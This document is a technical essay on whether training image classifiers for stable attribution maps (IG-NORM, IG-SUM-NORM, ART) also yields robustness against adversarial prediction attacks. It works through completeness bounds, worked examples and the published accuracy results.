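# Prediction robustness as a side effect of training for stable attributions

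## Two kinds of robustness and how each is measured

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as traffic signs or species of flower. To see which parts of a picture decided the answer, users often compute an attribution map, which scores each pixel by how much it contributed to the network's output. Someone with access to the network can change the predicted class by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. They can also change the map this way without changing the class.

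*Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) and *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment* (Singh, Kumari and colleagues, 2019) describe classifiers trained to keep their attribution maps stable under such alterations. These classifiers also kept the correct class under attack far more often than ordinary ones did. On a small set of flower photographs, one of Chen and colleagues' models classified 47.06% of the attacked test pictures correctly, compared with 41.91% for a model trained specifically to resist class-changing attacks.

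Prediction robustness is how well the predicted class withstands small input changes that an attacker picks in order to change it. Attribution robustness is how little the attribution map changes under a small input change that leaves the predicted class the same. Attribution-robust training is any training method whose stated aim is attribution robustness, such as Chen and colleagues' IG-NORM or Singh and colleagues' ART.

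### Logits, loss and input gradient

The network takes a picture as a list $x$ of pixel values and uses its adjustable parameters $\theta$ to compute one number per class. These numbers are the logits, $f(x)_1, \dots, f(x)_k$, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit.

Suppose a picture gets the logits 2, 1 and 0 for three classes. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum, which gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the true class $y$. The loss is about 0.41 if the first class is the true one and 2.41 if the third is. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the average loss.

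One can also hold $\theta$ fixed and work out how an output would change if a single pixel became slightly brighter. The list of these rates of change, one per pixel, is the input gradient. An attacker can use the input gradient of the loss to decide whether to brighten or darken each pixel. The input gradient of a logit is the simplest attribution map. *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* (2019) takes the gradient's absolute value at each pixel as that pixel's importance, but notes that the resulting maps look noisy and often fail to match human intuition.

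### Integrated Gradients and completeness

Plain gradients can also, besides being noisy, miss a feature that affects the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-feature example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays constant. The gradient at $x = 2$ is therefore zero, so a gradient map assigns zero attribution to the only feature.

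Their remedy, Integrated Gradients (IG), collects gradients along the whole way from a reference input $x'$, the baseline, to the input $x$. For pictures the baseline is normally an all-black image. The attribution of feature $i$ for an output $F$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

As $\alpha$ runs from 0 to 1, the point inside the brackets moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral averages the gradient along that line, and the factor in front multiplies the average by how far the feature has moved from its baseline value.

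IG satisfies completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference in output between the two ends of the path:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x').$$

For $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2 + x_1$, the output rises from 0 at the baseline $(0,0)$ to 8 at the input $(2,3)$. The partial derivatives are $x_2 + 1$ for the first feature and $x_1$ for the second, and the points on the path are $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. So the first feature gets $2\int_0^1(3\alpha + 1)\,d\alpha = 5$ and the second gets $3\int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha = 3$, which sum to the output change of 8. Multiplying each feature by its gradient at the input alone would give 8 and 6, which sum to 14 and don't match that change. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) makes the general point that completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution their meaning, so a score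 of 5 stands for five units of output.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with baseline $(0,0)$. IG assigns the whole change in output to $x_1$, while a method from the economics of cost-sharing, which also satisfies completeness, assigns half to each feature. They concede that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective". Further axioms single out IG's straight-line path, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each such proof fixes the class of attribution methods in advance, so IG is a well-motivated convention rather than the only correct method.

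Computers approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the path, so the resulting maps are only approximately complete. Sundararajan and colleagues found this sum accurate to within 5%. The formula also works between any two inputs and for any differentiable output. Chen and colleagues use this in training by taking the loss as $F$ and a path from a picture to a slightly perturbed copy of it, so that the attributions add up to the change in loss between the two.

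### Attacking the class and attacking the map

The standard attack on predictions is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to test networks and to train them. The attacker first sets a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, the largest change allowed to any one pixel. A common budget is 8/255, or 8 steps on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, so that a pixel at 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. From the original picture, or from a random point within the budget, the attack repeats

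$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + a\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big).$$

Each step moves every pixel by a fixed amount $a$ in whichever direction raises the loss $L$. The projection $\Pi$ then brings any pixel whose total change exceeds the budget back to the limit. PGD-40 takes 40 such steps. Chen and colleagues used $a = 2$ and a budget of 8 on images of traffic signs and flowers. With these settings, a pixel can reach the edge of its range in four steps, and the attack uses the remaining steps to search for a combination of pixel changes that raises the loss further.

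The attack on maps comes from Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. Their Iterative Feature Importance Attack looks for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta} D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{class}(x+\delta) = \mathrm{class}(x).$$

Here $I$ is the attribution map, $D$ measures how different two maps are, and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any pixel. In the top-$k$ version, the attacker lowers the combined score of the $k$ pixels that scored highest in the original map. Other versions shift the map's centre of mass or concentrate the scores in a region the attacker chooses. The attack updates the image as PGD does, using signed gradients and clipping to the budget.

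The algorithm checks the class only after running all the steps (300 in the original experiments). It then picks the picture whose map differs most among those produced along the way that still have the original class.

| | Prediction attack (PGD) | Attribution attack (Ghorbani and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises | the classification loss | the difference between the maps before and after |
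| Holds fixed | the network and the true label | the network and the predicted class |
| Budget | largest change per pixel, e.g. 8/255 | largest change per pixel, e.g. 8/255 |
| Derivative it needs | gradient of the loss | gradient of a map that is itself built from gradients |
| Succeeds when | the class changes | the map changes and the class does not |

The attack needs a second derivative, but a network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero almost everywhere and the attack has no gradient to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, while they compute the attack, and then test the resulting image on the original network.

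### Comparing two maps

Chen et al. and Singh et al. use the same two measures of how much the attack changes the attribution map.

Top-$k$ intersection is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels in the first map that are still among the $k$ highest in the second. Kendall's rank correlation uses the whole ranking. It goes through every pair of pixels and checks whether the two maps put the pair in the same order:

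$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in reversed order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

It equals 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed ones, and is around 0 for unrelated ones. Take a picture of five pixels:

| Pixel | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before the attack | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Score after the attack | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

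The top two pixels were A and B and are now C and A, so the top-2 intersection is one in two, or 50%. Of the ten pairs, four have swapped order (A–C, B–C, B–E and D–E) and six have not, so $\tau = (6-4)/10 = 0.2$.

Both numbers are hard to interpret without a reference point. Two unrelated maps of a 784-pixel MNIST digit would share about 13 of their top 100 pixels by chance. Ordinary networks can also lose much of the overlap without an attack. When Ghorbani and colleagues added random noise of size 8 on the 0–255 scale to ImageNet photographs, the top 1,000 pixels overlapped by less than 30% on average for each of the three attribution methods they tried.

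The measures can also rank two models in opposite orders. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, Chen and colleagues' IG-NORM model scored higher than an adversarially trained one on top-100 intersection (59.22% against 46.12%) but slightly lower on Kendall's correlation (0.6171 against 0.6251).

The choice of attribution method matters even more. Ghorbani and colleagues found IG the hardest to attack of their three methods, and Chen and colleagues chose it partly for that reason. When Singh and colleagues attacked an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the top-$k$ intersection was 40.25% for IG maps and 13.72% for plain gradient maps. An attribution robustness score therefore depends on both the network and the attribution method, and most published scores use IG, which is harder to attack.

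### Accuracy under attack, and training for it

Prediction robustness is simpler to measure. Natural accuracy is the share of unperturbed test pictures that the network classifies correctly, and adversarial accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after a named attack has perturbed them within a stated budget. For example, Singh and colleagues' ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a natural accuracy of 95.26% but an adversarial accuracy of 0% under PGD-40 at 8/255.

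Adversarial accuracy is an upper estimate of robustness, because a picture that survives PGD may fall to a better attack. A network can also look robust through gradient masking, where its gradients fail to lead the attack to adversarial inputs that exist. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which uses no gradients, is a harder test. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but their evidence comes from the networks they trained and may not apply to networks trained in other ways.

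Adversarial training, in their formulation, builds the attack into the objective:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

PGD approximately solves the inner maximisation, which is the attacker's problem. For each batch of training pictures, the trainer runs the attack and then updates $\theta$ on the perturbed pictures instead of the clean ones, which is the outer minimisation. Singh and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached 44.07% accuracy under PGD-40, but the training lowered its natural accuracy to 87.32%. Any claim about attribution-robust training has to be tested against this baseline.

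### Which inputs the attribution score covers

Researchers usually measure attribution robustness only on test pictures that the model classifies correctly. Chen and colleagues do this, and Ghorbani and colleagues drew their 512 ImageNet test pictures from the correctly classified ones. Models with different natural accuracies are therefore tested on different sets of pictures. Chen and colleagues' ordinary network correctly classifies 118 of the 136 photographs in the flower test set, and their IG-SUM-NORM network 112.

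Second, the attack must leave the predicted class unchanged, because an attribution map that changes along with the prediction isn't defective. In *Robust Explainability*, a tutorial on gradient-based attribution, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) argue that a map should stay the same when a small perturbation doesn't change the decision, and should change when an attack does.

But together the restrictions mean that the attribution score excludes every input on which a prediction attack succeeds, because the attribution attack has to discard inputs with the wrong class. For example, PGD changed the ordinary flower network's prediction on every test picture the network had classified correctly, for an adversarial accuracy of 0%. The network still received an attribution score, computed from perturbed pictures that kept their class. A fragile network may even score slightly better because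 of the rule, since the attacker has fewer admissible pictures to choose from.

A high attribution score therefore does not imply high adversarial accuracy. Ghorbani and colleagues observe that a purely linear classifier, the extreme case, has the same gradient at every input, so no perturbation can change its gradient map, yet a small perturbation across the decision boundary still changes its prediction. Using deep networks and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they also compared the direction that changes the map fastest with the direction that changes the prediction score fastest, and concluded that the two kinds of fragility can be orthogonal.

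## Theory: when stable attributions imply stable predictions

If the attributions of a picture add up to the network's output, the output can't change unless some of the attributions change as well. Singh and colleagues use this to connect the two kinds of robustness. Let $A(x)_j$ be pixel $j$'s attribution for the logit of the true class $y$, and assume that the attributions sum to that logit. Then for a picture $x$ and a perturbed copy $x'$,

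$$|f(x)_y - f(x')_y| = \Big|\sum_j \big(A(x)_j - A(x')_j\big)\Big| \le \sum_j |A(x)_j - A(x')_j| = \|A(x) - A(x')\|_1 .$$

The equality follows from completeness. The inequality holds because positive and negative changes can cancel in a plain sum but not in a sum of absolute values. Suppose three pixels have attributions 3, 2 and −1, for a logit of 4, and an attack changes them to 2.5, 2.5 and −1.2. The logit falls by only 0.2, while the absolute changes add up to 1.2.

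With IG, the baseline's logit appears in both sums, but it cancels when both maps use the same baseline. The bound doesn't cover plain gradient maps because their entries need not add up to the output.

### From one logit to the predicted class

A stable logit for the true class does not guarantee a stable prediction. Take a picture with logits 2, 1 and 0, and an attack that leaves the first logit at 2 but raises the second to 2.1. The prediction changes, even though the map for the first class may not have changed at all. The quantity to protect is the margin over each rival class $j$, $m_j(x) = f(x)_y - f(x)_j$. Applying the bound to both logits and adding gives

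$$m_j(x) - m_j(x') \le \|A_y(x) - A_y(x')\|_1 + \|A_j(x) - A_j(x')\|_1 ,$$

where $A_y$ and $A_j$ are the maps for the two classes. An attack that makes class $j$ win must bring the margin down to zero or below, so the two maps together must change by at least $m_j(x)$.

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, prove the same thing using the average of the two map changes instead of their sum. This two-class discrepancy is at least half the original margin for every successful attack. The bound does not depend on the perturbation budget, so even an attack that succeeds with a tiny perturbation has to change the maps by that much. Therefore, if no picture within the budget reaches the required discrepancy for any rival class, none of them changes the prediction.

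IG can give a slightly tighter bound. The IG map of a difference between two logits is the difference between their maps, so a single map explains the margin. The summed change in this map bounds the change in the margin and is never larger than the sum of the changes in the two logits' maps.

Attribution attacks discard any picture whose class has changed, but the bound works even if one checks only the remaining pictures, provided one also checks the rival's map. The usual attribution attack checks only the map of the predicted class. Class-preserving pictures are enough because the margin is continuous. On the straight line from $x$ to a misclassified picture, the margin falls from a positive value to zero. Just before the class flips, almost no margin is left, and the two maps have already changed by almost the full $m_j(x)$.

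How much it matters to leave out the second class's map seems to depend on the attribution method. Boopathy and colleagues built an attack that changes the predicted class while changing the attribution maps as little as possible, and measured the remaining discrepancy, normalised by each map's range. For successful attacks on CIFAR-10 using class activation maps, which score coarse image regions from the network's last convolutional layer, the discrepancy was 1.95 when it covered only the true class and 2.50 when it covered both classes. With IG maps, the figures were nearly equal, at 4.95 and 4.98.

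They also measured how tight the bound is. On a small MNIST network, the median discrepancy was 9.82 and the median lower bound was 8.11. On CIFAR-10, the medians were 4.36 and 3.54. Because these medians come from separate distributions, they don't show the gap for any one picture, but the bound is clearly fairly close to the discrepancy. However, the measurement used class activation maps, which usually have far fewer entries than a pixel-level IG map and so give changes less chance to cancel. The gap for IG could be much wider.

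A defender who wants to train with this bound doesn't know which rival class an attacker will choose. So Boopathy and colleagues replace the rival's term with an average over all the wrong classes, weighted by the probabilities the network gives them on the perturbed picture. This makes the penalty computable, but the guarantee doesn't carry over unchanged, because the weight on the attacker's class is usually below 1.

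### The objectives of Robust Attribution Regularization

Chen and colleagues start from the loss instead of the logits. Write $L(x)$ for the loss on picture $x$ with its true label, and $\mathrm{IG}^L(x, x')$ for the attributions of the change in loss along the path from $x$ to $x'$. Their general objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L(x) + \lambda \max_{x' \in N(x,\epsilon)} s\big(\mathrm{IG}^{L}(x, x')\big)\Big].$$

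Here $N(x,\epsilon)$ contains all pictures within the budget, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty, and the size function $s$ turns the list of attributions into one number. Different choices of $s$ give different training methods, several of which were already in use. The formulation also allows curved paths and attributions to hidden-layer units instead of pixels.

**Proposition 1.** Let $s$ be the plain sum and set $\lambda = 1$. By completeness the attributions sum to $L(x') - L(x)$, so the objective for one picture becomes

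$$L(x) + \max_{x'}\big(L(x') - L(x)\big) = \max_{x'} L(x'),$$

which is exactly adversarial training. Adversarial training is therefore a special case of attribution regularization, though a weak one. As Chen and colleagues point out, the sum is not a proper measure of size, because large attributions of opposite sign cancel in it. An adversarially trained network can have a small penalty of this kind while its individual attributions change a lot.

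**Proposition 2.** Approximating the IG integral by the gradient at the first point of the path gives the attributions $(x'_i - x_i)\,\partial L(x)/\partial x_i$. Under a per-pixel budget of $\epsilon$, their summed absolute value is largest when every pixel moves by the full $\epsilon$, which gives a penalty of $\epsilon\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1$. This is input-gradient regularization, a method that Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1992 to penalise large gradients. Chen and colleagues prove the result for a family of norms. The penalty ignores how the gradient changes between $x$ and $x'$.

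**Proposition 3.** Now take the loss itself as the "hidden layer", so that there is only one attribution, and let $s$ be the absolute value. With $\lambda = 1$ the objective is

$$L(x) + \max_{x'} |L(x') - L(x)| \ \ge\ \max_{x'} L(x').$$

The right-hand side is the adversarial loss, so a network that makes the left-hand side small also has a small adversarial loss.

The same argument applies to IG-NORM, which uses the sum of absolute attributions over pixels, $\|\mathrm{IG}^L(x,x')\|_1$. This sum is at least $|L(x') - L(x)|$, so with $\lambda = 1$ the IG-NORM objective is an upper bound on the adversarial loss. Chen and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and the traffic signs. They used 0.1 on the flower photographs, so there the objective is only guaranteed to be at least a tenth of the adversarial loss. The argument is unnecessary for IG-SUM-NORM, because its objective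 contains the adversarial loss as a separate term.

This makes the "side effect" much less surprising for these two methods. They penalize the total size of the attributions of the loss. The rise in loss that a prediction attack tries to cause is the sum of those attributions after positive and negative ones cancel, so reducing their total size also lowers an upper bound on that rise.

**Theorem 3** identifies a case in which there is no cancellation at all. Consider a one-layer binary classifier with weights $w$, labels $y = \pm 1$ and loss $g(-y\langle w, x\rangle)$, where $\langle w, x\rangle$ is the weighted sum of the inputs and $g$ is differentiable, non-decreasing and convex. Logistic regression fits this description. With the summed absolute attributions as $s$, $\lambda = 1$ and a per-input budget of $\epsilon$, the objective for one picture reduces to

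$$g\big(-y\langle w, x\rangle + \epsilon\|w\|_1\big),$$

which is again adversarial training. To see why, write $\Delta = x' - x$. The attribution of input $i$ is its share $w_i\Delta_i / \langle w, \Delta\rangle$ of the total change in loss. The worst perturbation moves each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, so all the shares are positive and the sum of absolute values equals the plain sum. Convexity ensures that no other perturbation gives a larger penalty, since the slope of $g$ only grows as its argument rises. In deeper networks a perturbation can raise the loss through some pixels and lower it through others, and the two objectives separate.

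Chen and colleagues penalise attributions along the direct path from $x$ to $x'$, while Singh and colleagues' bound uses the difference between two maps, each computed from the baseline. Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, write the direct-path attributions and the difference between the maps as equal, but in general only their sums are equal. For $F(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$, the IG map is $(0.5, 0.5)$ at the input $(1,1)$ and $(1,1)$ at $(1,2)$, so the maps differ by $(0.5, 0.5)$. On the direct path from $(1,1)$ to $(1,2)$, only $x_2$ changes, so the attributions are $(0, 1)$. Both pairs sum to 1, the change in output, so either quantity can bound the change in a prediction. But a small IG-NORM penalty does not directly bound the change in the map a user sees.

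### Stable maps with unstable predictions, and the reverse

All of these results limit the summed absolute change in attributions, whereas published attribution scores measure whether the ranking of the pixels stays the same. A numerical version of Ghorbani and colleagues' linear classifier example shows how much this difference matters.

Suppose a classifier has 1,000 inputs, each equal to 0.5, and weights of size 0.01, of which 520 are positive and 480 negative. It predicts the positive class if its score, the weighted sum of the inputs, is above zero. The score is $0.5 \times 0.01 \times (520 - 480) = 0.2$. An attacker lowers every input with a positive weight by 0.03 and raises the others by the same amount. This is roughly the common budget of 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each change lowers the score by 0.0003, and together they lower it by 0.3.

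| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Gradient for each input | ±0.01 | ±0.01 |
| IG score, inputs with positive weight | 0.0050 | 0.0047 |
| IG score, inputs with negative weight | −0.0050 | −0.0053 |

The predicted class flips, but the gradient map is identical and each IG score, computed with a zero baseline, changes by only 6%. No input overtakes another in the IG ranking. The cosine similarity between the two IG maps, which ignores their size, is 0.998. By any of the usual measures, the model's attributions are almost perfectly robust.

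The completeness bound still holds. The absolute changes add up to 0.3, which is more than the score of 0.2 that the attacker had to overcome. The change is small only relative to the total size of the attributions. The positive attributions sum to 2.6 and the negative ones to −2.4, so the classification depends on a difference of 0.2 and can flip when each sum shifts by a few per cent. The example is also consistent with Theorem 3, where the penalty depends on $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. This quantity is 0.3 here, so the model would count as fragile under training with that penalty.

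For gradient maps one can write down exactly what stability leaves out. Suppose that within the budget the gradient $g(x)$ of the margin never changes by more than $G$ in summed absolute value. Integrating the gradient along the path from $x$ to $x'$ gives

$$|m(x') - m(x)| \le \epsilon\,\|g(x)\|_1 + \epsilon\, G .$$

A perfectly stable gradient makes $G$ zero but does not reduce the first term, which is the effect of the gradient's size. In the linear model, $G = 0$ and the first term is $0.03 \times 10 = 0.3$, which accounts for all of the damage.

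Stable predictions do not imply stable attributions either. The function $F(x) = x + 0.001\sin(1000x)$ always stays within 0.001 of $x$, so a classifier that checks whether $F(x)$ exceeds 0.5 is about as robust as one that checks whether $x$ does. But a gradient attribution for $F$ is unstable, because the gradient, $1 + \cos(1000x)$, can change from 0 to 2 when the input moves by about 0.003.

IG would not fail in that example, because with a single input the IG score is just the change in output. With two inputs, it can fail too. A small ReLU network can compute $\min(x_1, x_2)$ exactly, and IG attributes the output of this function entirely to the smaller input. The output is 1 at both $(1, 1.01)$ and $(1.01, 1)$, but the whole attribution moves from $x_1$ to $x_2$.

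So a limit on the size of the attribution change guarantees stable predictions if it is small enough relative to the margin, while a high rank correlation, top-$k$ intersection or cosine similarity does not. However, *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment* (2022) shows that, in the broad class of networks it considers, two functions can have the same normalised gradient map but different values on a criterion that measures the size of the gradient change. For example, multiplying the weights of a bias-free last layer by ten makes every gradient ten times larger without changing any prediction or the look of any map. The paper therefore trains with both a size criterion and a cosine criterion. For prediction robustness, it is enough to divide the attribution change by the margin, because rescaling the logits multiplies both by the same factor. In the linear model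 this ratio is 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. A ratio below 1 over the whole budget would have ruled out an attack.

### Does the bound cover the trained networks?

An upper bound explains a trained network's robustness only if training makes the bound small. Chen and colleagues report that at the end of IG-NORM training on MNIST, the ordinary loss "typically stays at 1" while the IG term stays at 10 to 20. They take this as a sign that the optimisation hasn't worked well.

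A misclassified picture has a loss of at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, because some other class is at least as probable as the true one, so the true class has a probability of at most one half. If the ordinary loss plus the IG term stays below 0.69 for every perturbed copy of a picture, no attack within the budget can change its predicted class. If the value of 10 to 20 is for a single picture, it is between 14 and 29 times this threshold, and the bound doesn't guarantee that the prediction is robust.

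But the paper does not state whether the figures are per picture or summed over a training batch, which on MNIST held 50 pictures. The ordinary loss of about 1 suggests that they are sums. An average loss of 1 per picture would mean that the network typically gives the correct digit a probability of about 37%, which would be strange for a network with 98.74% natural accuracy. Divided by 50, the loss is 0.02, which is normal at that accuracy. This isn't conclusive, because a heavily regularised network can be right but unsure, and with ten classes 37% is often the highest probability. Logging the loss in a rerun of the paper's public code would settle the question.

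If the figures are sums, the IG term is 0.2 to 0.4 per picture and the total bound is 0.22 to 0.42 on average. An average below the 0.69 threshold doesn't protect every picture, but it limits how many can reach the threshold. At most 32% can if the average is 0.22, and at most 61% if it is 0.42. The bound would then guarantee an adversarial accuracy between 39% and 68%, compared with the 81.43% that Chen and colleagues measured. Even this guarantee is uncertain, because the figures come from training pictures and the IG term comes from a PGD search that may have missed the worst perturbation, so the true maximum could be higher.

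On the other datasets the bound probably fails under either reading. Chen and colleagues write that the attribution term typically ends up in the "tens to hundreds". The flower networks trained on batches of 16, so any batch total above 11 puts the average over the threshold. IG-SUM-NORM did better than adversarial training on the flower photographs, and the completeness bound is unlikely to explain that result.

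The penalty may still have had an effect. Adversarial training produces robust networks without certifying any individual prediction, and lowering a loose bound may well lower the quantity it bounds. But for most of these networks, the theory gives only a reason to expect some prediction robustness, not an estimate of how much.

### Alignment between the map and the picture

ART needs a separate argument, because it trains the gradient to resemble the image. Singh and colleagues justify this with a bound on how much the gradient $g^y$ of the true logit can change:

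$$\max_{\delta}\|g^y(x+\delta) - g^y(x)\| \le 2\max_{\delta}\|g^y(x+\delta) - (x+\delta)\| + \epsilon .$$

The bound follows from subtracting the picture from the gradient at both points and applying the triangle inequality. If the gradient stays close to the picture and the picture hardly changes, the gradient hardly changes either. The bound concerns gradients, which lack completeness, and it uses distances, whereas the ART loss uses cosine similarity. This derivation does not lead back to the completeness bound on the logits, which Singh and colleagues present as the connection to adversarial robustness.

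They also cite Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, who relate the distance to the decision boundary to what they call alignment. For a score function $\Psi$, the alignment is

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla\Psi(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla\Psi(x)\|} ,$$

which equals the length of the picture times the absolute cosine of its angle to the gradient. For a linear binary classifier without a constant term, $\alpha(x)$ is exactly the Euclidean distance from $x$ to the boundary. In the 1,000-input model the picture has length 15.8 and the cosine is only 0.04, so the boundary is 0.63 away. Alignment reveals the fragility here that the comparison of maps before and after the attack missed.

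To get from linear models to deep networks, Etmann and colleagues need several assumptions. If the linear piece of a ReLU network around $x$ extends at least as far as the boundary, the distance is

$$\rho(x) = \min_{j} \frac{f(x)_{i} - f(x)_j}{\|\nabla f(x)_{i} - \nabla f(x)_j\|} ,$$

where $i$ is the predicted class. They concede that real networks typically violate this condition, and treat the formula as an approximation, the linearised robustness. If the network also has no bias terms, then doubling the brightness of every pixel doubles every logit, and each logit equals $\langle x, \nabla f(x)_j\rangle$. Substituting this into the formula shows that the linearised robustness equals the alignment, provided one computes the alignment from the difference between the top logit and its nearest rival.

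With bias terms, the linearised robustness is at most the alignment of the predicted class's gradient plus two error terms, one for the biases and one for the angle between that gradient and the gradient of the logit difference. This upper limit means that a very robust network must have well-aligned gradients if the error terms are small. ART needs the converse, that better alignment makes a network more robust, but raising the limit does not push the decision boundary away. Etmann and colleagues also note that the limit can be far above the true value when image and gradient are nearly orthogonal. They use the inequalities to explain why robust networks have clearer maps, while Singh and colleagues use them to support training for alignment as a way to gain robustness.

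The bias-free case does give ART some support, however. ART's loss rewards a high cosine $c_y$ between the picture and the gradient of the true logit, and a low cosine $c_j$ between the picture and the gradient for the strongest wrong class $j$. If both gradients have length $R$, the logits are $R\|x\|c_y$ and $R\|x\|c_j$, and the two gradients differ by at most $2R$. The linearised distance to the boundary with class $j$ is then at least $\|x\|(c_y - c_j)/2$, so widening the gap between the cosines raises this lower bound. The cosine between the gradient and the picture can therefore constrain predictions, unlike the cosine between a map before and after an attack.

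It is hard to say how much of this applies to the networks that Singh and colleagues trained. They used wide residual networks, which normally include batch normalisation, and Etmann and colleagues count its running averages among the bias terms. The distances in the theory are Euclidean, while the attacks limit the change per pixel. On a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 colour values, a limit of 8/255 allows a Euclidean change of up to 1.74, and the linear approximation may not hold at that distance. Alignment also depends on how the image is represented. Subtracting a constant from every pixel changes the alignment, even if the network compensates so that all predictions and distances stay the same.

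To test their hypothesis, Etmann and colleagues trained networks with increasingly strong input-gradient regularization and measured their robustness and alignment. On ImageNet, median alignment rose with median robustness for all three attacks and for the linearised estimate. On MNIST, it rose and then levelled off. They varied robustness and observed alignment, so the experiment can't show what happens when training raises alignment directly. In 2019, *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness* treated that as an open empirical question. It describes Etmann and colleagues' theory as a result about linear models, and its authors knew of no earlier demonstration that forcing gradients to be interpretable makes a multiclass classifier more robust.

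## Training studies: the prediction robustness that was reported

Measuring how much prediction robustness attribution-robust training produces requires attacking the trained networks. Chen et al. and Singh et al. made 12 comparisons between their networks and adversarially trained ones, using attacks that limited how much each pixel could change. Adversarial training had higher adversarial accuracy in 11 of them, and attribution-robust training had higher adversarial accuracy in the other, by seven images in a test set of 136 flower photographs.

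The methods share the two-step loop of adversarial training but differ in what the attack tries to increase and which loss the training minimizes. If that loss includes the classification loss on perturbed images, the method trains for robust predictions, so the resulting robustness is at least partly intended.

### IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM

IG-NORM's attack looks for the perturbed copy $x^*$ of a picture $x$ with the largest attribution penalty. The trainer then holds $x^*$ fixed and changes the parameters to lower that penalty and the classification loss on the unperturbed picture. In IG-SUM-NORM, the attack raises and the trainer lowers the same expression,

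$$L(x^*) + \beta\,\|\mathrm{IG}^L(x, x^*)\|_1 .$$

The method amounts to adversarial training with an added attribution penalty, and with $\beta = 0$ it is ordinary adversarial training. Chen and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1 for traffic signs and to 0.1 for everything else. To save computing time, they approximate the IG integral with only 5 or 10 segments during the attack and 50 during the update.

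The experiments used four datasets. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST each have 10,000 greyscale test images of 28 by 28 pixels. For these, the experiments used a small network with two convolutional layers. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the perturbation budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for Fashion-MNIST, or about 77/255 and 26/255. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has 43 classes, with 34,799 training and 12,630 test images. The flower dataset has 17 species, with 72 training and 8 test images of each. For GTSRB and the flower dataset, the experiments used a small residual network and a budget of 8/255. Rotated, shifted and distorted copies increased the training sets to 10,000 images per class of sign and 1,000 per species of flower. The adversarially trained baseline had the same network, budget and number of updates.

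Ordinary networks classified almost none of the attacked images correctly on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and the flower dataset, and 21.05% on GTSRB. IG-NORM raised adversarial accuracy to 81.43% on MNIST, 65.95% on Fashion-MNIST and 75.24% on GTSRB, while adversarial training reached 92.47%, 73.01% and 83.24%. On these three datasets, IG-NORM achieved between 87% and 90% of the improvement that adversarial training did, even though its classification loss uses only unperturbed images. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that training for stable attributions can make predictions robust. IG-NORM did worse on the flower dataset, where it reached 24.26% and adversarial training reached 41.91%, so it achieved 58% of the improvement. The attribution penalty had a tenth of its usual weight there, which may be part of the reason.

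IG-SUM-NORM reached an adversarial accuracy of 88.17% on MNIST, 70.26% on Fashion-MNIST, 77.12% on GTSRB and 47.06% on the flowers dataset. These figures are closer to the baseline, but the method includes adversarial training, so they don't isolate the effect of the attribution penalty. Adding the penalty to adversarial training lowered adversarial accuracy on three of the four datasets, by 4.30 points on MNIST, 2.75 on Fashion-MNIST and 6.12 on GTSRB (about 773 test images). It raised accuracy on the flowers dataset by 5.15 points.

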